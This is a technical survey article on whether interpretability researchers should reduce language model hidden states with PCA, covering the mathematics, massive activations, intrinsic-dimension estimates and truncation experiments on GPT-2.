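# Full-width hidden states or PCA: whether to reduce the dimensions of language model activations

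## Hidden states, their width, and what PCA removes

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector of numbers that a language model holds for one token (a word or a piece of one) after one of its layers. In small open models, this vector usually has about 1,500 to 4,100 entries. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks represent and compute internally, record hidden states and search them for information such as whether an answer is correct or a prompt is an attack. Many first shorten the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that describes data along the directions in which they vary most. Others keep every entry because the part that PCA drops may hold the information they are looking for.

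Karl Pearson published the idea of PCA in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it in 1933. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to a simple recurrent network to follow the path of its hidden state as it processed a sentence word by word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention this early use in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability.

### Layer and position

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that (leaving out some rescaling) a layer computes

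h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The running total is called the residual stream, and researchers usually read hidden states from it. A model with 36 layers produces 18,000 hidden states for a text of 500 tokens, so a researcher has to choose a layer and a position.

Hidden states are often read at the last token of the prompt, because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole prompt. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses the last token to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in untrusted text or images). It also tests the average over all input positions. The last token gave the better F1, a score that combines precision and recall, in three of four settings. On text, the average was useless because it flagged more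 than 80% of harmless prompts on both models tested. On images, with Google's Gemma 3, the average did slightly better than the last token, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.83.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, predict the error in a model's probability for each option of a multiple-choice question and use it to correct the probability. They run the model once per option and average the hidden states over only the answer's tokens. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, which has 30 layers, corrections based on layers 17 to 21 helped most, while those based on layers 0 to 6 made accuracy worse than the uncorrected model's. Azov and colleagues average their detector's scores over a range of layers. On Gemma 3, layers 0 to 16 worked best on their validation data for text, and layers 17 to 33 for images. A result about PCA at one layer and position may therefore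 not hold at another.

### Width

The designers of a model choose its native width, *d*, before training. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists this width as `hidden_size`, a setting of a Qwen3 model with a default of 4,096. Nobody can simply change it after training, because every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream has *d* as one of its dimensions.

Configuration files and technical reports give the widths of current open models. The width of Qwen3-8B comes from its configuration file and that of Qwen3.8-27B from its model card, both published by Qwen, Alibaba's model team. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) lists three small models that interpretability researchers often use. For Gemma 4 E2B, the narrowest model in the table, the parameter count comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and the width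 from a third party's copy of the configuration on Hugging Face. The two largest models are from DeepSeek's report on its V4 models (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Width *d* | Source of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion effective, 5 billion in all | 1,536 | Hugging Face |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 2.2 billion | 2,048 | Azov and colleagues |
| Gemma 2-2B | 2 billion | 2,304 | *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* |
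| Qwen 3-4B | 4 billion | 2,560 | *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | Qwen |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 4,096 | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 5,120 | Qwen |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 7,168 | DeepSeek |

The range from 1,536 to 4,096 covers small models, and larger models can be wider. But width does not closely follow parameter count. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about 35 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and the same width, because most of its parameters are in "experts", alternative MLPs of which only a few run for each token.

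The term "hidden state" is also ambiguous for the DeepSeek models, because their residual stream holds four vectors of width *d* per token instead of one. That makes 16,384 numbers per token in Flash and 28,672 in Pro. Each layer receives a single vector of width *d*, which is a weighted mixture of the four, with weights that depend on the input. Recording only this vector therefore reduces the width fourfold before any PCA is applied.

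No operation in an ordinary residual stream singles out one axis, as Barez and colleagues explain. A feature (a property that the model represents) may therefore lie along any direction, and rotating the axes preserves the computation as long as the weights rotate with them. PCA also changes the axes, but that alone is not a good reason to object to it.

### Principal component analysis

Stacking *n* hidden states from the same layer as rows gives an *n* × *d* matrix H. PCA then has five steps.

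1. Centre the data. Compute the average row μ and subtract it from every row. Call the result X.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = XᵀX / (n − 1). It has *d* rows and *d* columns. The number in row *i* and column *j* measures how far entries *i* and *j* of the hidden state vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that C only stretches: C vⱼ = λⱼ vⱼ. They are perpendicular to one another, and each has length one. The eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance of the data along vⱼ. Sort them so that λ₁ is the largest. These directions are the principal components.
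4. Keep the first *k*, as the columns of a matrix Vₖ, and describe each hidden state by its *k* coordinates along them: z = Vₖᵀ(h − μ).
5. To return to the original space, reconstruct: ĥ = μ + Vₖz.

The explained variance is the share of the total variance that the kept components account for, (λ₁ + … + λₖ) divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The squared error of the reconstruction, summed over the sample and divided by n − 1, equals the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. No other choice of *k* directions gives a smaller error, so PCA is optimal among linear methods for compressing and reconstructing vectors. But none of the five steps uses labels for correctness or attacks, or information about what the model does next with the hidden state.

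If *k* equals *d*, PCA loses nothing, because it only shifts and rotates the hidden states (possibly with a reflection). Step 5 then returns every state exactly, and distances between states stay the same. Any linear function of the old coordinates is also a linear function of the new ones, with a weight vector of the same norm. Cosine similarities between raw states do change, because centring moves the origin. Some software also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation ("whitening"), a separate step that does alter distances.

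PCA loses information only when *k* is smaller than the number of directions in which the data vary. Two hidden states that differ only along the dropped directions become the same point, and no later analysis of the shortened vectors can tell them apart.

The number of examples also limits the number of useful components. Because the rows of X add up to zero, *n* examples yield at most n − 1 components with any variance. With 200 prompts and a width of 4,096, PCA finds at most 199 such components, and the other 3,897 directions have zero variance in the sample. Keeping all 199 loses nothing about those 200 prompts, but a new prompt's hidden state will generally lie partly outside the space that the original 200 span. PCA discards that part, and the loss can be severe when the sample is small.

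### Reducing early, late, or for a picture

Some researchers apply PCA during extraction. They fit the components on a first batch of text, then save only the *k* coordinates of each subsequent hidden state. If they don't also save the raw states, they can recover what PCA removed only by running the model again on the same text, which requires that they still have the model and the text, and have time to rerun it.

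Reducing at analysis is reversible. The full vectors stay on disk, and *k* is one more setting to try. Azov and colleagues handled it this way. They offered their detector 64, 128, 256 or 512 components, or no PCA at all, and let validation data decide. For text the choice fell on 64 components with Gemma 3, 128 with SmolVLM2 and 512 with Microsoft's Phi-3.5. For images it fell on no PCA with all three. One shouldn't read much into the second result, since a 64-component setting for Gemma 3 on images came out nearly level. What the procedure does establish is that the best *k* can vary eightfold between models on one task, which somebody who had fixed *k* at extraction could not have found out. (The components themselves should come from the training examples only. Otherwise information about the test set leaks into the analysis.)

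The third use is plotting. A scatter plot on a page has two dimensions, so hidden states must be reduced to fit, and the first two principal components are the standard choice. Elman's trajectories were plots of this kind. Losing the other dimensions does no harm as long as nobody takes measurements from the plot. Two classes that overlap in the plot may still be perfectly separable in one of the other 4,094 dimensions.

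### Probes and penalties

Most tests of whether PCA has removed something useful rely on a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is near 1 for examples that have the property and near 0 for the rest. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.

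The difference-of-means direction is the mean hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, so it needs no training. The probe's score is the dot product of the hidden state h with this direction. Researchers also add multiples of the direction to a model's activations to change the model's behaviour. Truncating with PCA keeps only the part of the direction that lies along the retained components.

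A probe at width 4,096 has 4,097 parameters to fit. With fewer examples than that, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones, and then fail on new data, which is called overfitting. Regularisation limits overfitting by adding a penalty on large weights, most often α‖w‖², to the training objective.

Regularisation and PCA truncation both reduce the weight on low-variance directions. Ridge regression, the simplest linear fit with this penalty, multiplies the fitted weight along component *j* by (n − 1)λⱼ / ((n − 1)λⱼ + α), which is near 1 where the variance is large and near 0 where it is small. Truncation multiplies the first *k* weights by 1 and the rest by 0. With a regularised probe at full width, the reduction is gradual, and a researcher can lower α if validation data suggest that the low-variance directions contain something useful, whereas lowering α can't recover directions that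 truncation has removed.

### The two arguments

Keeping hidden states at full width is more a practice than a stated rule. Miao and colleagues prefer full-dimensional probes to low-rank ones, but only for one task, predicting whether an answer is correct. The argument for keeping full width has the following premises.

1. Variance does not measure relevance. A direction along which hidden states hardly vary may still carry the property under study, or matter to the model's output.
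2. Nobody can restore a truncated state from its remaining coordinates.
3. Researchers can handle overfitting without truncation, by regularisation or by using a difference of means.
4. The cost is bearable: one state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes about 8 kilobytes.

Therefore researchers should record and analyse hidden states at native width.

A constructed example shows that premise 1 is coherent. Suppose hidden states have two entries. The first varies with a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to the label. The second is close to +1 for positive examples and close to −1 for negative ones. A probe on the first principal component, which explains 99% of the variance, has an AUROC of 0.5, while a probe on the second, which explains the remaining 1%, makes no errors. Whether real hidden states resemble this example is an empirical question. The superposition hypothesis gives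 one reason to suspect that they might. It holds that a model encodes many more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If so, almost any direction that PCA drops will contain a little of many features. However, Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

The opposing argument also starts from geometry.

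1. Activations occupy few dimensions. A small number of components accounts for most of the variance, and the *d* entries largely repeat one another.
2. The surplus carries noise. Dropping it makes the property easier to find, above all when examples are few.
3. Full width is unwieldy. It slows every distance calculation and calls for more labelled data.

Therefore researchers should reduce first and work with the *k* coordinates.

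Detector builders have practical reasons to use PCA. Azov and colleagues include it as an option in their detector to reduce noise and speed up inference. On images with Gemma 3, scoring one input against the stored examples took 1,024 milliseconds at full width and under 50 with 64 components. Training a probe on full-width states also takes more data. Miao and colleagues, who favour full width, judged 1,531 questions too few to train a probe on 4,096-dimensional states and used 8,400 instead.

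The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Someone who favours full width can accept that a hundred directions hold most of the variance and still deny that the rest is noise. What counts as noise also depends on the task, so a direction that only blurs the detection of jailbreaks may be the one that tracks correctness. This is a reason not to fix a single reduction for all later uses, though one can still be chosen for a particular task. Premises 2 and 4 of the case for full width, if true, are enough to justify saving the raw states. Justifying analysis at full width also requires premises 1 and 3, which depend on how hidden states behave in actual models.

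## Whether activations occupy only a few dimensions

The case for dimension reduction assumes that hidden states, however wide, occupy only a few dimensions. "Few dimensions" has at least three meanings, and the dimension counts they give for the same data can differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Variance counts, participation ratio and intrinsic dimension

The most common measure of dimensionality is the number of principal components needed to explain 90% or 95% of the variance. It shows how far PCA can shorten the vectors at a given squared error.

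The participation ratio does without a threshold. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If *m* eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, the ratio is *m*. If one eigenvalue far exceeds all the others combined, the ratio is close to 1.

Because the participation ratio uses squared eigenvalues, a single large eigenvalue can dominate it. Suppose states of width 4,096 have one eigenvalue of 3,000 and 4,095 eigenvalues of 1. The eigenvalues add up to 7,095 and their squares to 9,004,095, so the participation ratio is about 5.6. Without the large eigenvalue, it is 4,095. But six components would explain only 42% of the variance in the original data, and explaining 95% would take 3,742.

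Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the data lie. A coiled wire has intrinsic dimension 1, because the distance along the wire fixes a point on it, although the coil extends in three directions. The same can happen in far more directions. Take the curve

x(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos mt, sin mt),

with t spread evenly between 0 and 2π. One number, t, locates any point. But each of the 2m coordinates has a variance of ½ and no two are correlated, so all 2m eigenvalues are equal and PCA finds no direction that it can drop cheaply. The table compares this curve with the earlier example, whose data are assumed here to follow a normal distribution.

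| Data | Components for 95% of variance | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eigenvalue of 3,000 and 4,095 of 1 | 3,742 | 5.6 | 4,096 |
| The same without the large eigenvalue | 3,891 | 4,095 | 4,095 |
| The curve with m = 2,048 | 3,892 | 4,096 | 1 |

A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't justify truncation. Two coordinates of the curve, cos t and sin t, together determine t, but they aren't always enough for a linear probe. Suppose the label is the sign of cos 50t. At full width, one coordinate gives the label without error. With only cos t and sin t, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because moving t by half a turn reverses the sign of the weighted sum but doesn't change the label. A nonlinear classifier could still recover the label from these two coordinates. But PCA wouldn't rank that pair above any other, since all the eigenvalues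 are equal. If it kept cos 2t and sin 2t instead, values of t half a turn apart would become the same point, and no classifier could separate them.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few entries of a few hidden states are far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these entries in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely define an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a middle layer holds roughly 40,000 numbers for a short text, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is above 2,000, while the median is 0.2. All four lie in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only at the first token. Mistral-7B and Phi-2 also have them at other punctuation and at words with little meaning,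 such as "and" or "of".

These values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. PCA still picks them up because it measures variation across tokens, and the value is large at those few tokens and close to zero at all others. If a share p of tokens has the value A in one entry and the rest have zero, the variance of that entry is p(1 − p)A². For A = 2,500 and one token in 128, that is about 48,400. If the other 4,095 entries each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to 1,024. The first component then holds 98% of the variance but mainly separates one token in 128 from the rest.

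Real models come close to this. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) fitted PCA to middle-layer states from Wikipedia text, once with all tokens and once without certain positions. The table gives the percentage of the variance explained by the first component for texts cut at 128 tokens. Special tokens are those the tokenizer adds, such as a beginning-of-text marker.

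| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, activations appeared one-dimensional almost entirely because of the first token of each text. In Pythia and Qwen-2.5, the first principal component still accounted for about 90% of the variance or more after the first position was excluded. The Llama result depends on the tokenizer adding a marker at the beginning of the text. When Delisle and Tan switched that marker off, the first component accounted for 91% of the variance even without the first position.

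Removing tokens by norm (the length of the activation vector) can work better than removing them by position. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose norm was more than five times the median, and the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 99.7% to 2.9%.

The share also falls as the texts get longer. In Pythia-160M at layer 6, it was 88% with chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with contexts of 2,049. The formula above predicts a decline like this, because longer texts have fewer first positions per token. Two researchers studying the same layer of the same model can therefore disagree about how concentrated the variance is just because they split the text into different lengths.

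The first component's share of the variance also differs between layers. In Pythia-160M, it is 5% in the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), 59% after layer 2, about 93% after layers 3 to 5, and 6% after the final normalisation. In copies of the model with random weights it stays between 3.7% and 5.0%, so the concentration comes from training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tracked how it develops across the layers of Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values (massive activations), the residual stream carries them forward because each layer only adds to it, and a few late blocks add values of similar size with the opposite sign. Changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. The dominant component is therefore a by-product of how these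 models are built, and is weak evidence of how many dimensions language needs.

All this undermines the claim that a reduction "kept 95% of the variance". If the first component holds a share w of the variance and an analysis keeps a share s of the total, it keeps only (s − w) / (1 − w) of the variance outside the first component. For Pythia-160M over all tokens, keeping 95% of the total keeps about 34% of the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first component alone exceeds 95%, so a 95% target would put every hidden state on a single line. For Qwen-2.5-7B, even a 99.9% target can be met while keeping less than a quarter of the variance outside the first component. The participation ratio has the same problem because it cannot exceed 1/w², which is 1.07 for GPT-2 over all tokens.

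Delisle and Tan encountered the problem while working with sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers commonly judge these networks by explained variance. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance because they reproduced one dominant direction, the first principal component, almost exactly. They missed 33% of the variance outside that component.

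### Whether the leading components are worth keeping

A component can account for nearly all the variance but carry almost no information about the text. Delisle and Tan fitted ridge regressions to middle-layer states to predict how common the current token is, and tested them on new articles. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component explained none of the variation in token frequency (R² = 0.00), while the rest of the state explained 92%. They also fitted regressions for the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component alone reached an R² of 0.05. The full state reached 0.74, and so did the state without the first component.

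In one exception, Llama-3.1-8B, the first component explained 32% of the variation in surprisal (how improbable the model found the actual next token), while all other directions together explained 19%. That may be because the component marks the first position, where the next token is hard to guess.

The model still depends on these directions. Delisle and Tan replaced the first component's coefficient with its average over all tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 13 to 100 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 13 to about 4,600 in Qwen-2.5-7B. When they instead used the average for the same token position, Llama's perplexity returned to 13, but Qwen's only fell to 85. Sun, Chen and colleagues had seen the same pattern in LLaMA2-7B. Setting four massive activations to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, while setting them to their mean values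 left perplexity unchanged at 5.47. The model relies on these values as constants, in part because they draw attention towards the tokens that have them, but a constant is almost no help in comparing texts.

Even before large language models, researchers suspected that leading principal components can be a hindrance. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, worked with word2vec and GloVe, methods that give every word one fixed vector, typically with 300 entries. They subtracted the average vector and then removed the two or three leading principal components. On a test of similarity between rare words, the correlation of GloVe's scores with human judgements rose from 0.46 to 0.52. Most other tests also improved, though GloVe's result fell from 0.77 to 0.74 on one of the seven similarity tests. The first two components largely encoded how common a word is. Mu and Viswanath remarked that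 their method reverses the usual practice of denoising by removing the weakest directions. Truncating with PCA follows the usual practice, so it keeps the components they removed.

A newer experiment suggests something similar about the hidden states of a chat model, though these differ greatly from static word vectors. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) removed leading components from the last-token states at layer 12 of LLaMA2-7B-Chat while it answered multiple-choice questions. Removing the first component left the meaning of 87% of the answers unchanged. It mostly changed the format, such as a stock opening before the answer. A classifier built on the first component of these states would therefore learn mainly how the model phrases a reply.

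Removing the first three components had a larger effect. The model then went through the options one at a time and gave reasons for each. Components 2 and 3 therefore seem to help the model get from reasons to a conclusion, and a rule that discards all leading components would remove them. These results come from one model and one set of questions, and the same removals at layers 6 and 20 did not change the final answers.

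Outlier dimensions are easily confused with massive activations. An outlier dimension is an entry with extreme values at a large share of tokens, while a massive activation is a single value at one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which coincided with the dimensions of the massive activations. PCA subtracts each entry's mean, so an outlier dimension affects the components only to the extent that its values vary across tokens.

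Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found that outlier dimensions in the last layer push the model towards predicting frequent words, and that the remaining dimensions counteract this push where the context calls for something else. The outlier dimensions are therefore worth keeping when studying which word the model will choose, though removing them might help when studying whether an answer is correct.

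Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, object to treating extreme dimensions as artefacts. They identify these dimensions by magnitude and find that some respond to numbers and symbols or to the terminology of a particular field. If so, dropping the top components is no more reliable as a general rule than keeping them, because large variance does not show whether a direction is useful.

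### Estimates of intrinsic dimension by layer

Defenders of reduction can accept everything above and point to intrinsic dimension, for which published estimates are strikingly small.

Most estimators use the distances between neighbouring points. In a region with D dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power D, so when D is large, a point's second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than its nearest. The TwoNN estimator takes the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller and estimates D as roughly 1 divided by the average logarithm of that ratio. If the second neighbour is typically 5% farther away than the first, the estimate is about 20.

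Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reports intrinsic dimensions of 1% to 3% of the width in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a typical range of 5 to 38 for models 768 to 4,096 wide, and the range does not seem to grow with model size. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applies TwoNN to the last-token states of Wikipedia passages, 10,000 at a time, in models wider than 3,500. The estimates stay orders of magnitude below the width in every layer and peak in the middle layers. In some models, including OLMo, Pythia and Qwen, they peak again near the last layer. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm*, also find that the dimension rises and then falls, to about ten. They use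 their own measure, based on dot products between the tokens of a text, so their figure is not directly comparable.

The estimates depend heavily on the sample, which makes their agreement less impressive. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. In a sample of ordinary text with more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer. When the sample had 25 words of each kind and 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

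The estimate depends on whether a point's neighbours end in the same word. If N hidden states are split evenly among n different final words, each word has m = N/n states. States of the same word in different contexts tend to lie close together. An estimator that uses the k nearest neighbours therefore stays within one word's cluster while k is smaller than m, and measures how context changes that word. Once k/2 reaches m, both of the neighbours it compares must belong to other words, and it measures how the vocabulary is laid out. The switch begins at n = N/k, which is about 78 different words for 10,000 states and 128 neighbours. Osman and colleagues found it there in all eight models they tested.

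The peak in the middle layers remained after these checks, so it is probably a real feature of the models. A second, sharper peak in the late layers appeared only in samples close to the switch, and Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, doubt that these numbers measure dimension. They show that TwoNN and similar estimators underestimate the true dimension, and that the error grows as that dimension rises. They also dispute the usual defence that the estimates are lower bounds and that comparisons between layers remain valid. Nearly every component of a neural network is a Lipschitz function, meaning that it can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and such a function cannot raise the dimension of its input. They use this to prove that the true dimension cannot increase from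 one layer to the next, yet the estimates do increase in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, among others.

The proof is less decisive for last-token states, because a layer computes the last token's new state from the states at all earlier positions. The dimension of the last-token states alone could therefore rise as attention brings in information from the rest of the prompt. Schulte and Rügamer's second argument avoids this difficulty. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many texts, and so only countably many hidden states, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. The argument is correct, but under this definition of dimension every language model has zero-dimensional hidden states, so it doesn't help in choosing *k*.

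Schulte and Rügamer's most useful finding is that, across layers, the estimates rise and fall with the entropy of the eigenvalues, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is component *j*'s share of the variance. Entropy is high when many directions share the variance and low when a few account for most of it. It is closely related to the participation ratio, 1/Σ pⱼ². The evidence is that the curves look similar, and Schulte and Rügamer claim no more than that. If they are right, a mid-layer peak means the variance there is spread over more linear directions, which is a reason to keep more components in the middle layers. An estimate of 20 would still not mean that 20 components are enough, as the curve of sines and cosines shows.

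### Superposition and the directions that single texts use

The superposition hypothesis, that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, is a reason to expect useful information in many directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so features interfere little with each other as long as only a few are active at a time. With 40 equally strong features active, their combined interference with the reading of another feature is about √40/64, or a tenth of a feature's strength.

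Truncation makes the interference worse. Suppose a researcher keeps 410 of the 4,096 dimensions and the features point in directions unrelated to the components. Each feature direction then keeps about 32% of its length, and the interference from 40 active features grows from a tenth of the signal to almost a third. In practice, PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so strong and frequent features would lose less than this and rare ones more. This would make it harder to detect a rare property, such as an attack that occurs in one prompt in a thousand.

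The variance of real activations is unevenly distributed across dimensions, but it is far from one-dimensional. In GPT-2, with the first position excluded, the first component holds 3.9% of the variance, 30 times the share it would have if all 768 directions had the same variance. The eigenvalues would be nearly equal if a model used very many random feature directions equally often and equally strongly.

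In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, the LessWrong user tailcalled (2024) ran a small experiment to measure how many directions a single text needs. Tailcalled collected the hidden states of a short text from all layers and found their leading directions with a method similar to PCA, then restricted the output of every layer to the first *n* of these directions and raised *n* until the model gave the text the same probability as before. A paragraph about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of 4,096 directions. The subspaces for four such texts overlapped about as much as random subspaces of the same sizes would. Of 1,291 texts that the model had generated, about half used even the least-used direction.

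The author, who had hoped to find subject-specific directions, calls this a null result and offers three possible explanations, including superposition and the method's mixing of all layers together. The figure of 1,886 may also be low because the paragraph is short. It has only about 70 tokens, and with one vector per token in each of 32 layers, its states could span at most about 2,300 dimensions, so a longer text might have needed more. The experiment still gives a reason not to fit components on one kind of text and apply them to another, because the second kind may rely on directions that hardly varied in the first.

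### Cleaning the data before counting dimensions

Most problems with variance counts have simple remedies. The first is to list the largest eigenvalues and plot vector norms by token position for each layer under study, which will show whether a few tokens dominate. Massive tokens stand out clearly. At layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3-8B-Base, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm all removed the same share of tokens. At layer 30, the massive tokens were smaller relative to the rest, and the cutoff of 20 times the median removed none.

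The next step is to drop those tokens and fit PCA again. In models that have massive activations only at the first token, excluding that position is enough. In others, it is safer to drop every token whose norm exceeds a cutoff. A researcher who reads only the last token of each prompt already avoids the first position, unless a prompt has only one token. They should still check the norms, because some models have massive activations at punctuation and line breaks, and prompts often end with one of these.

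Components fitted to the remaining tokens work badly on the excluded ones. When Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 without the massive tokens and then applied it to all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, which is worse than predicting the average state every time. If the model has to keep running, the states of the excluded tokens should pass through unchanged.

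An alternative is to keep every token but subtract the first component, train the autoencoder on what remains, and then add the component back, as Delisle and Tan do. One test of an autoencoder is whether its 50 most important directions reappear when training starts from a different random seed. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% reappeared without the subtraction and between 73% and 99.5% with it. In Pythia-160M, removing one component raised the share from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 49 more brought no steady improvement. So a single direction caused the problem, which is a reason to remove only one component unless the spectrum gives grounds for removing more.

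Standardising, or dividing each entry by its standard deviation, also stops one entry from dominating. It works because extreme values occur in individual entries, which is surprising because no operation in the residual stream singles out particular entries. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out normalisation layers and rounding errors as the cause. They suspect that the cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight, but they did not prove it.

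Massive tokens should be removed before standardising. In the constructed example with one massive token in 128, the affected entry has a standard deviation of about 220, so standardising with that token included would shrink the entry's ordinary variation across the other tokens from 0.5 to 0.002. Standardising also gives nearly constant entries the same weight as entries that vary widely, which can amplify noise.

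Researchers can also scale every hidden state to the same length. For one of OpenAI's published autoencoders for GPT-2, the share of variance missed outside the first component was 10.9 times the share missed overall in the original space. The ratio fell to 1.03 when each state was centred and scaled. Scaling loses the vector's length, which may be informative, unless the researcher saves it separately.

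A figure such as "95% of the variance" is meaningful once the researcher has cleaned the data and reported which layer and tokens the figure refers to, how long the texts were, and how much of the variance the first component explained.

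## Whether the model uses the directions PCA discards

Even on clean data, the share of variance that PCA keeps does not show whether the model uses the rest. The last 5% of the variance may be noise, or later layers may depend on it. To find out, researchers remove the discarded directions from the hidden states while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text.

### How to truncate a running model

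The test has five steps.

1. Run the model on sample text, record the hidden states at one layer, and compute their mean μ and their principal components.
2. Run the model on new text up to that layer.
3. Truncate each state to *k* components and reconstruct it: ĥ = μ + VₖVₖᵀ(h − μ).
4. Put ĥ in place of h and let the remaining layers run.
5. Compare the predictions with those of the unaltered model.

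The new state ĥ still has *d* entries, so it fits the model's weight matrices. Since PCA with *k* = *d* loses nothing, any damage comes from dropping components.

The usual measure is perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A perplexity of 47 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities was 1/47.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, applied the procedure to a small network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei, and a few components recovered most of its accuracy. But a language model has to keep track of far more than that network, whose only inputs are the number of protons, the number of neutrons and the property to predict.

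### GPT-2 with truncated states

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) ran the test on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, 12 blocks (layers) and a width of 768. The truncation covered blocks 3 to 8.

| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Multiple of the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 73 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 11 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 3.1 |
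| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 1 |

The variance column makes the truncated states look more complete than they are. After block 3, two components hold 90% of the variance, probably because of the massive activations that Delisle and Tan found at GPT-2's first token. Keeping eight components therefore drops about half of the remaining 10%, and keeping 64 drops about a tenth of it. Keeping 256 drops only about a hundredth of it, but perplexity still triples.

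Part of the damage comes from altering six blocks at once. If each block contributed equally to the rise in log-perplexity, keeping 256 components at a single block would raise perplexity only from 47 to about 57, though this is a rough guess. Another of Salfati's experiments also suggests that errors build up. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, while replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151.

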